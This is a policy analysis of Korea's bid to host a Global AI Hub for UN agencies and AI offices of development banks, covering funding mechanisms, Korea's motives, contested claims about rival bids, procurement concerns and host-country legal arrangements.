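Besides the World Bank, two development banks, the IDB and the ADB, have signed memorandums for AI offices in Korea. The IDB plans to open its office by 2027. The African Development Bank has signed a letter of intent. The EBRD and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration (CABEI) joined the May declaration, but by early December 2026 neither had a public agreement to open an AI office in Korea. The IMF had also given no public answer by then beyond the interest Georgieva expressed in April.

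Dealing with one bank at a time is simpler than planning a single hub with nine UN agencies. Korea already pays into funds at several of the banks, so officials on both sides know each other and have a way to move money.

| Organisation | Agreement on an AI office in Korea | Korean money | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDB | Letter of intent, 27 October 2025; memorandum, 16 April 2026 | Part of $20 million in new grants | By 2027 |
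| ADB | Memorandum, 3 May 2026 | Trust fund agreement, 11 November 2026 | Not yet open |
| African Development Bank | Letter of intent, 9 September 2026 | To come from Korean public and private institutions | No date given |
| EBRD | None public | None public | None public |
| CABEI | None public | An existing fund for technical cooperation | None public |
| IMF | None public | None public | None public |

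### The IDB's package

The IDB's letter of intent was part of a package marking Korea's twenty years as a member. The IDB listed five elements: the AI hub, the grants, loan guarantees, joint financing for private companies, and more jobs for Koreans at the bank. The package covers energy, critical minerals and infrastructure as well as AI, so much of the money could go to projects unrelated to the hub.

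The IDB and its two sister institutions provided $25 billion of financing in 2024, according to The Korea Times. The $20 million in grants, only part of which is for the hub, is less than 0.1% of that total. A hub with a budget that small would matter mainly if it changed how the bank spends the rest of its money.

Goldfajn told the newspaper that the hub should bring AI into farming, food production and energy supply in Latin America. He also wanted it to attract Korean staff. The group already employed 42 Koreans and had brought recruiters to Seoul to interview for 15 more posts.

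Korea holds only 0.004% of the votes at the IDB, the same as China, while the United States holds 30%, according to the finance ministry (기획재정부) press release *구윤철 부총리, 미주개발은행(IDB) 총재 면담* (2025). Korea can therefore expect more influence from a fund, an office and well-placed staff than from its vote.

The memorandum of April 2026 added a target date, and a Korean official said the office should help Korean firms join IDB projects. Asia Business Daily reported no address, staff numbers or separate budget for it. In August the bank approved a project that builds on the package. IDB's *2026 Korea-LAC Trade & Innovation Forum* (2026) describes the project as covering trade, joint investment, supply chains and business contacts between Korea and Latin America. The project shows that the wider partnership is active, but it does not advance the AI office.

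### How Korea's money works inside a bank

A trust fund is money that a donor gives a bank to manage for an agreed purpose. The bank keeps it separate from its own capital and usually spends it on grants for studies, training, pilot projects or specialists. Nobody has to repay a grant, so a trust fund can pay for ideas too uncertain for a loan.

Mozambique used a Korean company's technology to build a system for tracking medicines. Korea's AI and digital fund at the World Bank will help neighbouring countries adopt the system and add AI that looks for suspicious transactions and forecasts demand, 서 reported. A health ministry could then notice sooner that medicines were disappearing from a warehouse or that a district was about to run out. The project was the first the fund approved after the Digital Knowledge Center opened.

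In co-financing, two lenders each pay for part of a project. Korea often does this through the state-owned Export-Import Bank of Korea (Korea Eximbank). Just before the IDB package came out, Korea Eximbank signed a memorandum with IDB Invest, the arm of the IDB group that finances private companies. Asia Business Daily's *Export-Import Bank of Korea Signs $300 Million MOU with IDB Invest* describes a plan for up to $300 million in joint financing over five years, an average of $60 million a year if the two banks find enough suitable projects.

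Korea also lends to governments alongside the IDB, sometimes on easier terms than the bank offers. When they announced an earlier $300 million agreement, the IDB said that mixing in cheaper Korean money makes its loans more attractive to borrowers. An older infrastructure facility had grown to nearly $2 billion by 2023, and the partners had allocated nearly half of it by October 2025. Korean co-financing therefore reaches projects, though finding them can take years.

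The package includes a credit-substitution guarantee, under which Korea promises to pay if a particular borrower does not. A development bank has to keep some of its own capital in reserve in case borrowers fail to repay, and it keeps more for riskier borrowers. With the guarantee, the bank can treat the loan as though it depended on Korea's stronger credit, hold less capital against it, and use the difference to support new loans.

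To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the IDB has lent $100 million to a government with a poor credit rating and holds $60 million of capital against the risk. Korea then guarantees the whole loan, and we assume for simplicity that the bank no longer needs to hold any capital against it. If a typical new loan requires $20 million of capital for every $100 million lent, the freed $60 million can support another $300 million of loans. Korea pays nothing at the start, but it could lose up to $100 million if the original borrower defaults.

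The IDB expects the guarantee to increase its lending to governments by three to four times the amount guaranteed. The extra lending would go to AI, digital technology, energy and critical minerals, where the bank's strategy and Korea's priorities overlap. Governments would still have to repay the loans with interest. The bank described the guarantee as an offer, and its announcement gives no amount.

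### What had the ADB agreed by April?

Koo made his April statement before he signed the memorandum of 3 May, and Asia Business Daily's report on the memorandum mentions no earlier agreement. At the signing, Koo also explained the Global AI Hub to the ADB's president and asked the bank to take part. The president expressed support.

Negotiators had probably settled most of the memorandum by mid-April, since the signing followed within weeks. So Koo had some reason to say the ADB had agreed to an AI centre of its own. But in May he was still asking the bank to join the wider hub.

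The newspaper's English article names Masatsugu Asakawa as the ADB's president, but Masato Kanda held the post by then, as The Korea Times' *Korea Eximbank sets up $500 mil. critical minerals supply chain alliance* (2026) shows. Kanda and the head of Korea Eximbank signed the $500 million critical minerals arrangement in Samarkand on the same day as the AI memorandum, so AI was only one of the things Korea wanted from the bank.

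CAID's tasks are to build AI into development projects and to help developing countries use AI themselves. If the ADB were preparing a loan for flood defences, for example, the centre's staff might help add a model that forecasts river levels, then train the national weather service to run it. The training may take longer than installing the model, but without it the forecasts could stop when the foreign experts leave.

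The two sides signed the trust fund agreement in Seoul on 11 November, during their annual high-level talks, giving the plan a source of money, 오 reported. Its support for the centre's operation is especially useful because donors often prefer to pay for projects rather than salaries and rent. The agreement is the strongest public evidence so far that a second bank will follow the World Bank, although CAID had not yet opened.

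### The African Development Bank

The African Development Bank was not on Koo's list in April, but five months later Koo and the bank's president, Sidi Ould Tah, signed a letter of intent in Seoul, at a conference of Korean and African ministers on AI and digital infrastructure. The letter proposes a Korea-Africa hub where governments, financial institutions, universities, research centres and companies would develop AI projects for Africa. It also supports using AI in projects the bank finances.

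The bank expects the hub to be in Korea and to draw on public and private Korean money, according to its press release, which allAfrica republished. Korea and the bank will review the hub's progress during its first two years and may then widen its role. At the review, they should at least have to explain what the hub has done, or why it has not opened.

Private money could make the hub larger, but it would also create a conflict of interest, because a company that pays for the hub might hope to sell its products through the hub's projects. The partners would need to decide who chooses the projects and whether funders can bid for the work.

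The bank signed two other agreements at the conference that show more clearly how the work might begin. One is a three-year letter of intent with Korea's National Information Society Agency. It covers rules for managing data, datasets that AI systems can use, and training for officials and engineers, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank and Korea's National Information Society Agency Deepen Partnership* (2026). The agency would provide technical knowledge, and the bank would identify what African countries need and look for funding.

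The other is a memorandum with Korea Eximbank that covers AI, digital technology, minerals and renewable energy. It thoroughly revises a 2005 agreement, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea Eximbank taps Africa's AI, minerals, infrastructure markets*. The two agreements bring in a technical adviser and a lender before the hub has an office. That order is sensible, since the partners could start on datasets and training without one.

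Korea and the bank also have a long-established trust fund, KOAFEC, named after the Korea-Africa Economic Cooperation conference. At a joint press conference with Ould Tah, Koo described the fund as part of twenty years of growing cooperation and said Korea wanted to do more in AI, according to allAfrica's *South Korea, Africa Pledge Deeper Ai Partnership to Accelerate Continent's Digital Transformation* (2026). Korea had paid in $132.82 million by the end of May 2026, making KOAFEC the bank's largest active single-donor fund.

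The bank says about $50 million of this went to technical assistance and project preparation, and helped finance more than 40 operations worth over $6 billion. Comparing the two figures overstates what the grants achieved, because the $6 billion is the full value of the operations and some of them would surely have gone ahead without Korean help. The figures are better evidence that KOAFEC can prepare projects the bank then finances, which is what an AI hub would need to do.

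### The EBRD and CABEI

There is some sign of talks with the EBRD since Koo's April statement. A social media post says Korea's vice finance minister, Heo Jang, met the bank's first vice-president to discuss a hub. Heo also asked for a larger Korean role in the bank's infrastructure projects. PulseAugur's *South Korea partners with EBRD to launch AI Hub* says the two sides are working together to establish a hub, but it is a machine-written summary of that one post, which reports only a discussion of the hub.

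Korea had another chance to promote the hub at the EBRD's 2026 annual meeting in Latvia. Its written statement (EBRD, 2026) is mostly about economic reform. In it, Korea invites all the bank's members to support its AI basic society initiative but does not mention a hub or an office. Those members include many governments that Korea might want as partners, so the omission suggests that the talks had not produced much to announce.

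CABEI, a smaller bank with 15 member countries (MOEF, 2025), has lent in Central America since 1960. Koo did not name it in April either, but by the time it joined the May declaration, it had closer practical ties with Korea than the EBRD seems to have.

CABEI already has an office in Seoul. It signed an agreement there with Korea's trade promotion agency to help Korean companies take part in climate change and digital technology projects, according to Asia Business Daily's *KOTRA and CABEI to Cooperate on Securing Central American Projects*. Korea also has a trust fund at the bank for technical cooperation. MOEF's *First Vice Minister Lee Hyoung Il Explores Directions* (2025) reports that the two sides amended the fund's terms in November 2025 to make it work better and help Korean companies enter the Central American market.

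CABEI could probably add a few AI specialists to its Seoul office faster than a bank with no staff in Korea could open an office, and it may not need a separate memorandum to do so. But it has not yet appointed anyone or announced a programme, so the May declaration is the only public sign that it plans to add them.

### The IMF's answer

Koo met Georgieva on 17 April and told her that the Global AI Hub would be at the centre of Korea's work on AI skills in vulnerable countries. Asia Business Daily reports that she was interested in the idea, but mentions no agreement on an office, staff or money.

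The IMF did not join the May declaration and had not publicly given an answer by early December. This does not mean it has refused. Talks may be continuing in private, or the IMF may prefer to help with courses without opening anything in Korea.

A modest IMF arrangement in Korea would have a precedent. The IMF and Singapore's government have jointly run a training institute since 1998, where officials from Asia and the Pacific study subjects such as public finance and banking supervision. A Korean version could start with visiting teachers. It might teach tax officials to use AI to spot false returns, or help finance ministries judge whether a forecasting model is reliable.

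### Linking the banks to the UN hub

Koo's plan to have the banks finance what the UN hub has tested requires the hub and the banks to share information. A development bank can lend enough to install a tool across a country, but its staff may not know which tools have worked. The banks' AI offices could pass the UN hub's findings to the people who prepare loans.

Suppose the UN hub and the WHO test software in twenty Guatemalan clinics that predicts when vaccines will run out. They record how often the clinics ran short before and after the trial, and what the software cost to run. The IDB's office in Korea passes the results to colleagues who work on Guatemala. A grant from the Korean fund then pays for a study of which other clinics have power and an internet connection, and who would repair the equipment. If the results are good, the government could borrow from the IDB to extend the service,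 perhaps with a cheaper loan from Korea Eximbank for part of the cost.

The government might still say no. A UN pilot is usually funded by a grant, while the national version would add to the country's debt and compete with roads and schools for money. The hub could help by measuring costs from the start and asking the finance ministry early what it would pay for, since a health ministry's enthusiasm would not be enough.

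Some UN work fits this plan badly. Governments are often reluctant to borrow to help refugees, who are not their citizens, and a country at war may be unable to take a normal loan. Tools for the UNHCR or the WFP would often need grants for as long as people used them. Vaccines, farming and employment services look like better places to start, because governments already fund them every year.

Timing could also be a problem, because a bank can take a year or more to prepare a large loan, and a pilot's staff may leave when its grant runs out. Trust funds could keep the service running in the meantime. This may be the most useful way for Korea to spend money on the plan, and it would cost much less than a nationwide system.

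The government has not yet explained how the handover would work or which banks it expects to take part. On 19 October 2026 Park counted five development banks in the Global AI Hub, but the next day Lee Hyoung-il spoke of six, The Korea Herald reported. The sixth is probably the African Development Bank, which signed its letter after the May declaration. If so, Lee's count also includes planned centres for the EBRD and CABEI, although neither has a public agreement for one.

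The banks' AI centres may not be in one building. The World Bank's centre is in Songdo, CABEI's office is in Seoul, and the UN hub has no site. Separate offices could still share results and meet regularly, but they would need someone whose job is to match pilots with lenders. The science and finance ministries would have to agree on who does that job and who pays for it.

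## Why did Korea want the hubs, and why might the organisations choose it?

Korea wants more influence over how the world uses AI, and more foreign customers for its technology companies. The organisations are short of money and AI specialists, and Korea offered them funding and a ready-made plan. Korean officials say they beat six countries that offered more money, but no one outside Korea appears to have publicly confirmed this.

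### From a party committee to a task force

The plan for the UN hub goes back to 2024, when Lee Jae-myung, then leader of the opposition Democratic Party, asked the lawmaker Cha Ji-ho to develop an AI strategy. The party set up a Future Governance Committee that November. There, Cha and Kim Woochang, a professor at the science university KAIST, drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies, The Asia Business Daily reported. Cha knew senior UN officials from his years teaching at the University of Manchester and working with Doctors Without Borders.

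After Lee became president in June 2025, Kim Woochang joined the presidential office as AI policy secretary. The newspaper treats the APEC summit in Gyeongju that autumn as the turning point. APEC's leaders recognised Korea's plan for an Asia-Pacific AI centre, and Kim Woochang then proposed bringing other international organisations' AI work to Korea too. He and Cha coordinated a task force under Prime Minister Kim Min-seok. After negotiators' late-night meetings with the organisations, Kim Woochang would revise the strategy with the presidential office at dawn.

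The task force first met formally only a week before the Geneva signing, so much of the negotiating probably happened earlier. Koo had already called publicly for a UN AI headquarters in September 2025, a month before the summit that supposedly inspired the idea.

Korea and the World Bank announced the Bank's centre in December 2024, when Yoon Suk Yeol was still president. Yoon's government had also hosted a global AI summit and a conference on military AI that year. Lee's government partly inherited this policy and expanded it, mainly by aiming to gather the AI work of many organisations in one country.

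### The Asia-Pacific centre and its zones

Korea decided to establish an AI centre, which it will fund and run independently. The APEC leaders did not create one of their own in Gyeongju. In their AI initiative for 2026–2030, they "acknowledge Korea's decision as host economy", along with similar efforts by other members.

An APEC official told The Asia Business Daily that some countries had opposed the centre. The official said the agreement was reached thanks to all-night work by Oh Hyun-joo, a deputy director of Korea's National Security Office. The final wording looks like a compromise, because the other members neither pay for the centre nor have to follow its advice.

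Lee told the leaders that the centre would help countries exchange AI policies and narrow the gaps between them, according to *President Lee* (Seong, 2025). Since then, the most visible work has been on AI zones in Korea, which grew out of the same summit but have a more commercial purpose.

The science ministry wants the zones to attract companies, skilled workers and data from across the region. It planned to spend 10.5 billion won (about $7 million at April's exchange rate) on them in 2026 and to keep supporting them until 2030, according to 박 (2026) in *글로벌 이어 '아태 AI 허브'까지…韓, 세계 AI 거점 속도낸다*. Companies could test robots or medical AI there without some of the usual regulations and would get priority access to government computing power. Officials were also considering visa-free entry for foreign AI workers.

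In September, the ministry invited applications from seven regions that already had government-backed AI clusters, including Busan, Daegu and the newly merged region of South Jeolla and Gwangju. Each project would receive an average of 2.3 billion won over two years, according to *정부, 아태 AI 특화지구 7곳 확정…지역 거점 '글로벌 실증허브'로* (이, 2026). In the first year, the money would fund trials, such as on-demand self-driving buses. In the second, it would help companies find investors and foreign partners and comply with foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act. Groups led by a Korean AI company with foreign AI companies as partners would get preference.

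The port city of Pohang had been seeking the Asia-Pacific centre since November 2025, citing the international research institutes it already hosts, Asia Business Daily reported. By July 2026, Pohang and nearby Ulsan were also competing for a zone, although neither city is in any of the seven eligible regions.

The call for applications is mostly about testing and selling technology. It offers little of the policy exchange that Lee promised in Gyeongju, so the zones could succeed as industrial policy without delivering that part of the APEC plan.

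### What Korea hopes to gain

Prestige is an obvious motive. Officials in the presidential office told The Asia Business Daily that winning the hub would help Korea go beyond its goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers. In July, the ETNews column *유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026) compared the hub to Geneva, where many UN agencies have their headquarters. Breeze in Busan describes a more modest ambition. Korea is already known for making chips and catching up quickly with new technology, and it also wants other countries to trust it to help govern that technology.

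The AI basic society gives the bid a moral purpose. In Gyeongju, Lee promised a global version in which "all of humanity can equally benefit from technological advancement". At home, the idea includes using AI to help people receive benefits without applying for them and to improve emergency care and remote medicine, as set out in the government's AI action plan of February 2026.

An official in Cha's office said this approach treated AI as a basic social good rather than just a way to make money, which matched the UN's philosophy. Vice science minister Ryu Je-myung similarly told ambassadors in October that the benefits of AI should reach the whole global community, ZDNet Korea reported. Almost any UN agency could endorse that aim, which makes it useful in diplomacy, but it gives little guidance on what the hub should do first.

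Korea also wants to influence international rules on AI. The action plan calls for Korea to lead cooperation on AI technology and norms at the UN and at international AI summits. The plan's opening pages note that China announced plans in July 2025 to lead on global technical standards and international cooperation.

Standards can be worth a lot of money to companies that already meet them. Suppose the hub recommends that hospital AI systems store records in a particular format. If Korean companies already use that format, they can sell their products unchanged, while competitors have to rewrite their software. The format might still be the best one for patients, but Korea would also have a commercial reason to recommend it.

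The action plan also calls for a strategy to export Korean AI as a "full stack", a package that might include chips, data centres, models and finished services. Cha wants Korea to lead the use of AI in healthcare and education, where governments and development banks are important buyers. Businesses are interested too. At a forum in Seoul in June, the head of the software company PTC in Korea said many executives were asking how Korean companies could use AI to make a global impact, according to Park (2026), in *Ambassadors, business leaders gather to chart Korea's path as global AI leader*.

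These aims can conflict. UN agencies are more likely to trust a hub that serves every country, but Korean voters and companies may want to know what Korea gets for its money.

### What the organisations could gain

Many UN agencies need new donors. The United States, long the largest, cut its foreign aid sharply in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026. The cuts were especially hard on the WFP, the IOM and the UNHCR, which had relied heavily on American money. The UN secretary-general also began cutting costs in 2025, partly by moving some jobs from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities.

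Korea's negotiators saw an opportunity in these cuts. An agency that is laying people off may welcome a host that pays for an office and a few specialists, even if the sum is small. Money is a likely motive, but the agency heads have not confirmed it. In public, they have talked about jobs and inequality rather than their budgets.

The agencies also struggle to hire AI specialists because technology companies can pay much more than the UN. A shared team would let each agency use specialists it could not afford to employ full-time.

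The two-stage plan for a joint platform probably helped as well. An agency that proposed such a platform might seem to want control over the others' work. Korea could propose one without taking sides, and its negotiators believe the plan did more to persuade the agencies than money alone could have.

The hubs build on the development banks' existing ties with Korea, as well as on its trust funds. In 2025 Korea's science ministry and the World Bank jointly ran APEC's first forum on digital technology and AI, according to the World Bank's *Korea Holds Inaugural APEC Digital & AI Forum*. An office in Korea also gives a bank another reason to ask the country, a willing donor, for more funding.

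Korea's location was a disadvantage because American and European staff preferred to work in Western countries, according to The Asia Business Daily. This could become a bigger problem when the agencies have to send staff to Korea.

### Did seven countries compete?

In late May 2026, The Asia Business Daily reported that Korea had competed with the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India to host the hub. A senior Korean official told the newspaper the others had offered "far more than Korea did", and said Korea had won through its competence and vision.

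The report relies on the presidential office, the government and the ruling party. It gives no amounts or dates for the rival offers and names no agency that received one. It includes second-hand praise for Korea's plan from UN officials, but nobody from the UN or the other six governments confirms the offers in it, and there appears to be no public confirmation elsewhere. By contrast, when Korea won the headquarters of the Green Climate Fund in 2012, the six candidate countries were publicly known and the fund's board voted on the host.

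The claim that the United States and Switzerland outbid Korea fits poorly with what is known about them. The same article blames some of the UN's problems on the suspension of US funding, so it would be surprising if Washington had also offered the UN a large sum to host an AI hub. The article also reports that senior White House officials and the Swiss president called Korea's plan innovative. Switzerland discussed support for the hub with Prime Minister Kim Min-seok in March, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea seeks support for global AI hub*. This would be odd behaviour for two countries that had outbid Korea, although governments do sometimes praise a rival's plan or step aside for it.

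China also wanted to host an international AI body. In Gyeongju, President Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Chinese state media had earlier reported that Shanghai might host its headquarters, according to TechInformed. This would be a new organisation, not a shared centre for existing UN agencies.

The most likely explanation is that several governments had talked with individual agencies about hosting some kind of AI work, and Korean officials later described these talks as a single contest. If so, the officials exaggerated the claim rather than invented it. They had good reason to make their victory sound impressive. A month before the article appeared, the presidential office announced that Lee had given Cha a plaque for his work on the AI basic society.

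If the rival offers were real and talks with Korea stall, the agencies could still return to a richer bidder, because they have signed nothing that would stop them.

### Can a US ally be a trusted host?

Korea is a military ally of the United States and a major producer of memory chips, which AI data centres need. The United States and China both treat AI as part of their strategic rivalry. A government on bad terms with the United States might therefore hesitate to send health or migration data to Korea, or might suspect that the hub would promote American policies.

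Korean supporters answer that the country does not depend on the U.S. or China. According to the official in Cha's office, the UN side recognised Korea as a place where countries could share data safely "without being dependent" on either. Such independence would be a strong argument for Korea, but the government's own action plan gives several reasons to doubt it.

The plan lists a world-class Korean AI model as a future goal. It also says that Korea relies heavily on foreign suppliers for processors and has only about 3% of the world market for non-memory chips. An annex recommends government-wide agreements to use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all of which are American.

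The claim about safe data also has problems. The plan describes serious hacking in Korea, including attacks on companies with security certificates and a breach of government networks. Other rich countries face similar attacks, but the agencies would need to inspect the hub's security before entrusting it with medical records.

The argument is more convincing if it is limited to control over data. The hub would still need foreign chips, but American chips do not by themselves let the US government read the data they process. The hub would have much more control over its data if it ran a Korean model on its own servers, kept American and Chinese cloud companies out of sensitive work, and let outside experts check the system.

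A host also does not have to be neutral. The UN is headquartered in New York, and the World Bank, the IMF and the IDB are in Washington. Korea can point to Gyeongju, where it won support for an AI text from both the United States and China. The presidential office called this the first leaders' agreement on AI to include both countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues*. The text was fairly easy to accept, though, because it relies on voluntary steps and recognises that members have different AI policies.

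Breeze in Busan argues that Korea should drop any claim to neutrality and show that it can keep national politics out of the hub's work. It recommends clear legal terms, broad access and some distance from the promotion of Korean industry. Broad access would be hard to extend to North Korea, which belongs to the WHO and the ITU, because South Korean law restricts contact with North Koreans. The agencies may want to know early whether a North Korean health official could take part in a course at the hub.

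### Would the hubs favour Korean suppliers?

Korean officials have been open about their commercial hopes. Koo described the plan to the World Bank's president as a way for Korean AI companies to expand abroad. 김 reported in November that Incheon, which wants to host the UN hub, has set up a working group to help technology that passes local trials reach foreign markets. A poor country that asks the hub for neutral advice might reasonably wonder whether it will be steered towards Korean products.

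The development banks' procurement rules offer some protection. When a government borrows from one of them to buy a computer system, it normally has to follow the bank's rules on competition. World Bank tenders are open to companies from almost every country. The ADB and the IDB generally limit bidding to companies from their member countries, which include Korea.

However, much of the decision may come before the tender. The table shows the stages of a project under the World Bank's rules, which are broadly similar to the other banks' rules.

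| Stage | What the rules do | How a supplier could still gain an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and pilot | Require competition for many purchases paid for by a grant | A company can offer a free trial, and officials get used to its product |
| Design of the tender | Discourage brand names; normally bar a consultant that designed the system from supplying it | Officials may describe the features of the product they already know |
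| Choice of supplier | Require published criteria and let losing bidders complain | The pilot company already knows the ministry and its data |
| Later expansion | Require a reason for buying without competition | The need to match existing equipment can be a valid reason |

Suppose a health ministry tests a Korean appointment system in ten hospitals without inviting competing bids. The staff learn to use it, and the patients' records end up in its format. When the ministry later holds a tender for 200 hospitals, other companies can bid, but they have to add the cost of moving the records and retraining the staff. The Korean company could win because of the earlier test, even if the tender is fair.

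The banks' rules also may not cover money that Korea lends separately. Korea Eximbank manages low-interest government loans that often require the borrower to buy from Korean companies. If the World Bank pays for a hospital network's software and Korea Eximbank pays for its computers, the two purchases may follow different rules. The borrower should compare the total cost, since expensive equipment can outweigh the savings from a low interest rate.

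Supporters of the hubs can reasonably reply that other countries mix aid with business too. UNDP's AI hub in Rome also works with companies, and UNDP reported that the governor of a Korean province went there in August to study how it does so. Some governments also want what Korea sells. At the June forum in Seoul, Uzbekistan's ambassador praised Korea's support for its AI companies and hoped Uzbekistan could follow the same path. A good Korean option could mean lower prices and more bargaining power for a country that would otherwise choose between American and Chinese systems.

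That benefit depends on the country also being able to reject the Korean option. The hubs could help by testing products from several countries side by side, publishing what each costs to run, and requiring every pilot to store its data in a format that other companies can use. Korean companies might win fewer contracts, but the ones they won would be easier to defend.

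## What must be settled before the UN hub can open?

Korea and the agencies still need a binding legal agreement, a building, a multi-year budget, and staff. By early December 2026, neither side had announced a host country agreement, and the government had not chosen a city. In May, officials were aiming to launch the hub in 2027, The Asia Business Daily reported. A small temporary office could open by then, but a permanent one will more likely take until 2028, judging by how long Korea needed for the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries and has its headquarters in Songdo.

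### What a host country agreement covers

Governments give international organisations legal protection because a host that could search their files or arrest their staff could also control their work. Korea already provides much of this protection under two conventions it has joined. One, from 1946, covers the UN and its own programmes, such as UNDP and UNICEF. The other, from 1947, is for specialised agencies, such as the ILO, ITU and WHO. Governments accept the 1947 convention one agency at a time, so lawyers would have to check Korea's position on each. Neither convention covers the IOM, which relies on agreements with individual countries.

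A host country agreement applies these general rules to a particular office and fills the gaps.

| Subject | What the parties have to agree | How it could matter at the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Whether the hub can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name | If it cannot, one of the agencies must sign the lease and hire the joint staff |
| Immunity | Who has protection from Korean courts, and for which acts | A specialist's official report would have protection, but a car accident on holiday normally would not |
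| Premises and archives | When Korean officials may enter, and who guards and maintains the building | Police would need permission to come in or take records |
| Tax | Exemptions for salaries, purchases and imports | The hub could import servers without paying customs duty |
| Visas | Entry for staff, families and visitors, and whether spouses may work | A health official from a country with no Korean embassy could still attend a course |
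| Data | Who controls the files, including those that outside companies store | A cloud company would know what to do if Korean police asked for refugee records |

Both conventions require the organisations to offer another way to settle private disputes, usually arbitration, so a landlord owed rent would still have a remedy despite the agency's immunity. An agency's head can also waive an employee's immunity, and should do so when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests.

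The provisions on data will probably need the most new drafting. The conventions protect an organisation's "archives", which lawyers generally take to include electronic files, but diplomats wrote them decades before cloud computing. If the UNHCR keeps refugee records on a Korean company's servers, the police cannot seize files from the UNHCR's office, but they might order the company to hand over the records. The agreement should make clear that the records still belong to the UNHCR, and that the company must refuse the order and tell the agency about it.

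If specialists train an AI model on data from both the WHO and the IOM, each agency may want a say in who can copy it, and one may later want its data removed. Korea cannot settle these questions for the agencies, so they also need an agreement among themselves, ideally before training starts.

### Who has to approve it?

Korea's foreign ministry would normally negotiate the agreement, the cabinet would review it and the president would ratify it. Under Article 60 of the constitution, the National Assembly must also consent to treaties that place a heavy financial burden on the state or deal with matters that need legislation, so a full agreement with new tax exemptions would probably need a vote, while a short one that only applies the existing conventions might not.

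President Lee's party has a majority, so the vote should not be the main obstacle. The plan also has backing at the top of government. After the Geneva signing, the government moved the project to a national committee under the prime minister, according to Breeze in Busan, and Lee's AI policy secretary briefed the committee on 24 March.

Approval could be slower on the UN side. An agency's head can usually sign the agreement for a small donor-funded office, and UN lawyers in New York normally review such agreements for programmes like UNDP. Moving permanent posts or spending members' dues is harder because member states control the budget. The current two-year budgets of the ILO, ITU and WHO run to the end of 2027. Any of these agencies could shift some money before then, but a hub that opens in 2027 will probably depend almost entirely on funding from Korea and other donors.

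### Nine agencies on one site

UN agencies can easily share a building, as they do in many capitals, where each keeps its own legal status and they split the cost of guards, cleaning and meeting rooms. The hub is also supposed to run joint projects and possibly have a joint team of AI specialists, so someone has to be legally responsible for the common work.

The agencies could create a new organisation with its own legal personality. This would give the hub a clear identity, but they would have to agree on a constitution, a governing board and a way to choose the director, and their member states might object to another UN body. Alternatively, each agency could sign its own agreement with Korea. This would preserve the agencies' independence, but Korea could end up with nine different sets of terms for staff in the same hub.

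Letting one agency act for the others looks quicker. The UN, UNDP and the WHO did something similar in 1971 when they set up a shared computing centre in Geneva, now the UN International Computing Centre. It serves many UN organisations but relies on the WHO for its legal status. For the hub, the ITU or UNDP could sign the lease, employ the joint team and hold the money, while the others sent staff under a common agreement. The lead agency would gain influence, so the others would probably want seats on a steering committee.

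Even then, colleagues would work under different rules. Staff of the ILO, ITU, WHO, IOM and WFP take employment disputes to a tribunal that the ILO runs, while staff of UNDP, UNEP, UNHCR and UNICEF use the UN's own system. The hub would need a rule for which agency investigates if, for example, an IOM employee complained about a UNICEF manager. The development banks would add more rules if they moved in. The five that joined the May declaration already have some immunity in Korea because Korea is a member of each.

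None of this is unusual for the UN, and good lawyers could draft most of it in a few months once they know what the hub will do. A training centre with borrowed staff needs a fairly simple agreement, much shorter than one for a laboratory that holds medical records from twenty countries.

### Would Korea's AI law apply?

Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Companies have to tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label some of its output. They have further duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and hiring, including managing risks and ensuring human oversight. The science ministry can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted.

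It is unclear whether a UN agency that offers a free tool would count as an AI business under the Act. In practice, the agency's immunity would matter more. The ministry could not inspect the hub without permission or make the agency pay a fine, so it could not enforce the Act as it could against a company. The agency would still have a general duty to cooperate with the Korean authorities.

Suppose the WHO uses a hospital in Incheon to test a Korean start-up's software for deciding which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The hospital and the start-up have no immunity, so they would have to follow Korean law. If the software put a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue, the patient could sue the hospital and the start-up but probably not the WHO. The three partners should therefore agree before the test who checks the software, who can stop it, and who pays if it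 causes harm.

Korea's privacy law may be an even bigger concern for the hospital. Once patient records reach an agency with immunity, the Korean privacy regulator has little power to get them back. It would be safer for the hospital to keep the records and let the WHO's specialists test the model there.

The hub could also promise publicly to meet the Act's main requirements and let outside experts audit its tools. This would answer any complaint that Korea expects more of its own companies than of the organisations it hosts. Officials would have to keep up with changes to the Act, as ZDNet Korea reported on 16 November that the government planned to adjust it to support business innovation.

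Breeze in Busan sees the Act as a modest advantage for Korea's bid because it shows that the country has an organised system for governing AI. But most countries that use the hub's tools will have different rules or none, so a tool that meets Korean law would still need checking against local law.

### The Green Climate Fund

Korea has been through this process before. In October 2012 the Green Climate Fund's board chose Songdo over bids from Germany, Mexico, Namibia, Poland and Switzerland. Countries at the UN climate conference in Doha endorsed the choice that December.

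Korea and the fund signed a headquarters agreement in June 2013, and it took effect in August after the National Assembly approved it. The headquarters opened on 4 December, less than fourteen months after the board's decision. A temporary secretariat in Bonn, Germany, carried on the work until then.

| Stage | Green Climate Fund | Global AI Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the host country | Board vote, October 2012 | Non-binding letter, March 2026 |
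| Building | Part of Korea's bid | City still to choose |
| Legal agreement signed | June 2013 | None announced |
| Agreement in force | August 2013 | None |
| Opening | December 2013 | Aim of 2027 |
| First projects approved | November 2015 | None |

Korea offered the fund free office space in a new tower, $1 million a year towards running costs until 2019, and $40 million to help developing countries prepare for climate finance. It later pledged $100 million, $200 million and $300 million in successive funding rounds. These pledges were for climate projects around the world, and Korea might have given some of the money even if it hadn't hosted the fund. Still, other members tend to expect a host to be generous, and they could expect the same of Korea with the AI hub.

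After the fund opened, its board took almost two years to approve the first projects. Hiring was difficult, partly because some candidates did not want to move their families to Songdo. The director resigned in 2018 after a board meeting that broke down in disputes and approved no projects. Korea could do little about disputes between rich and poor countries on the board, but it did choose the location.

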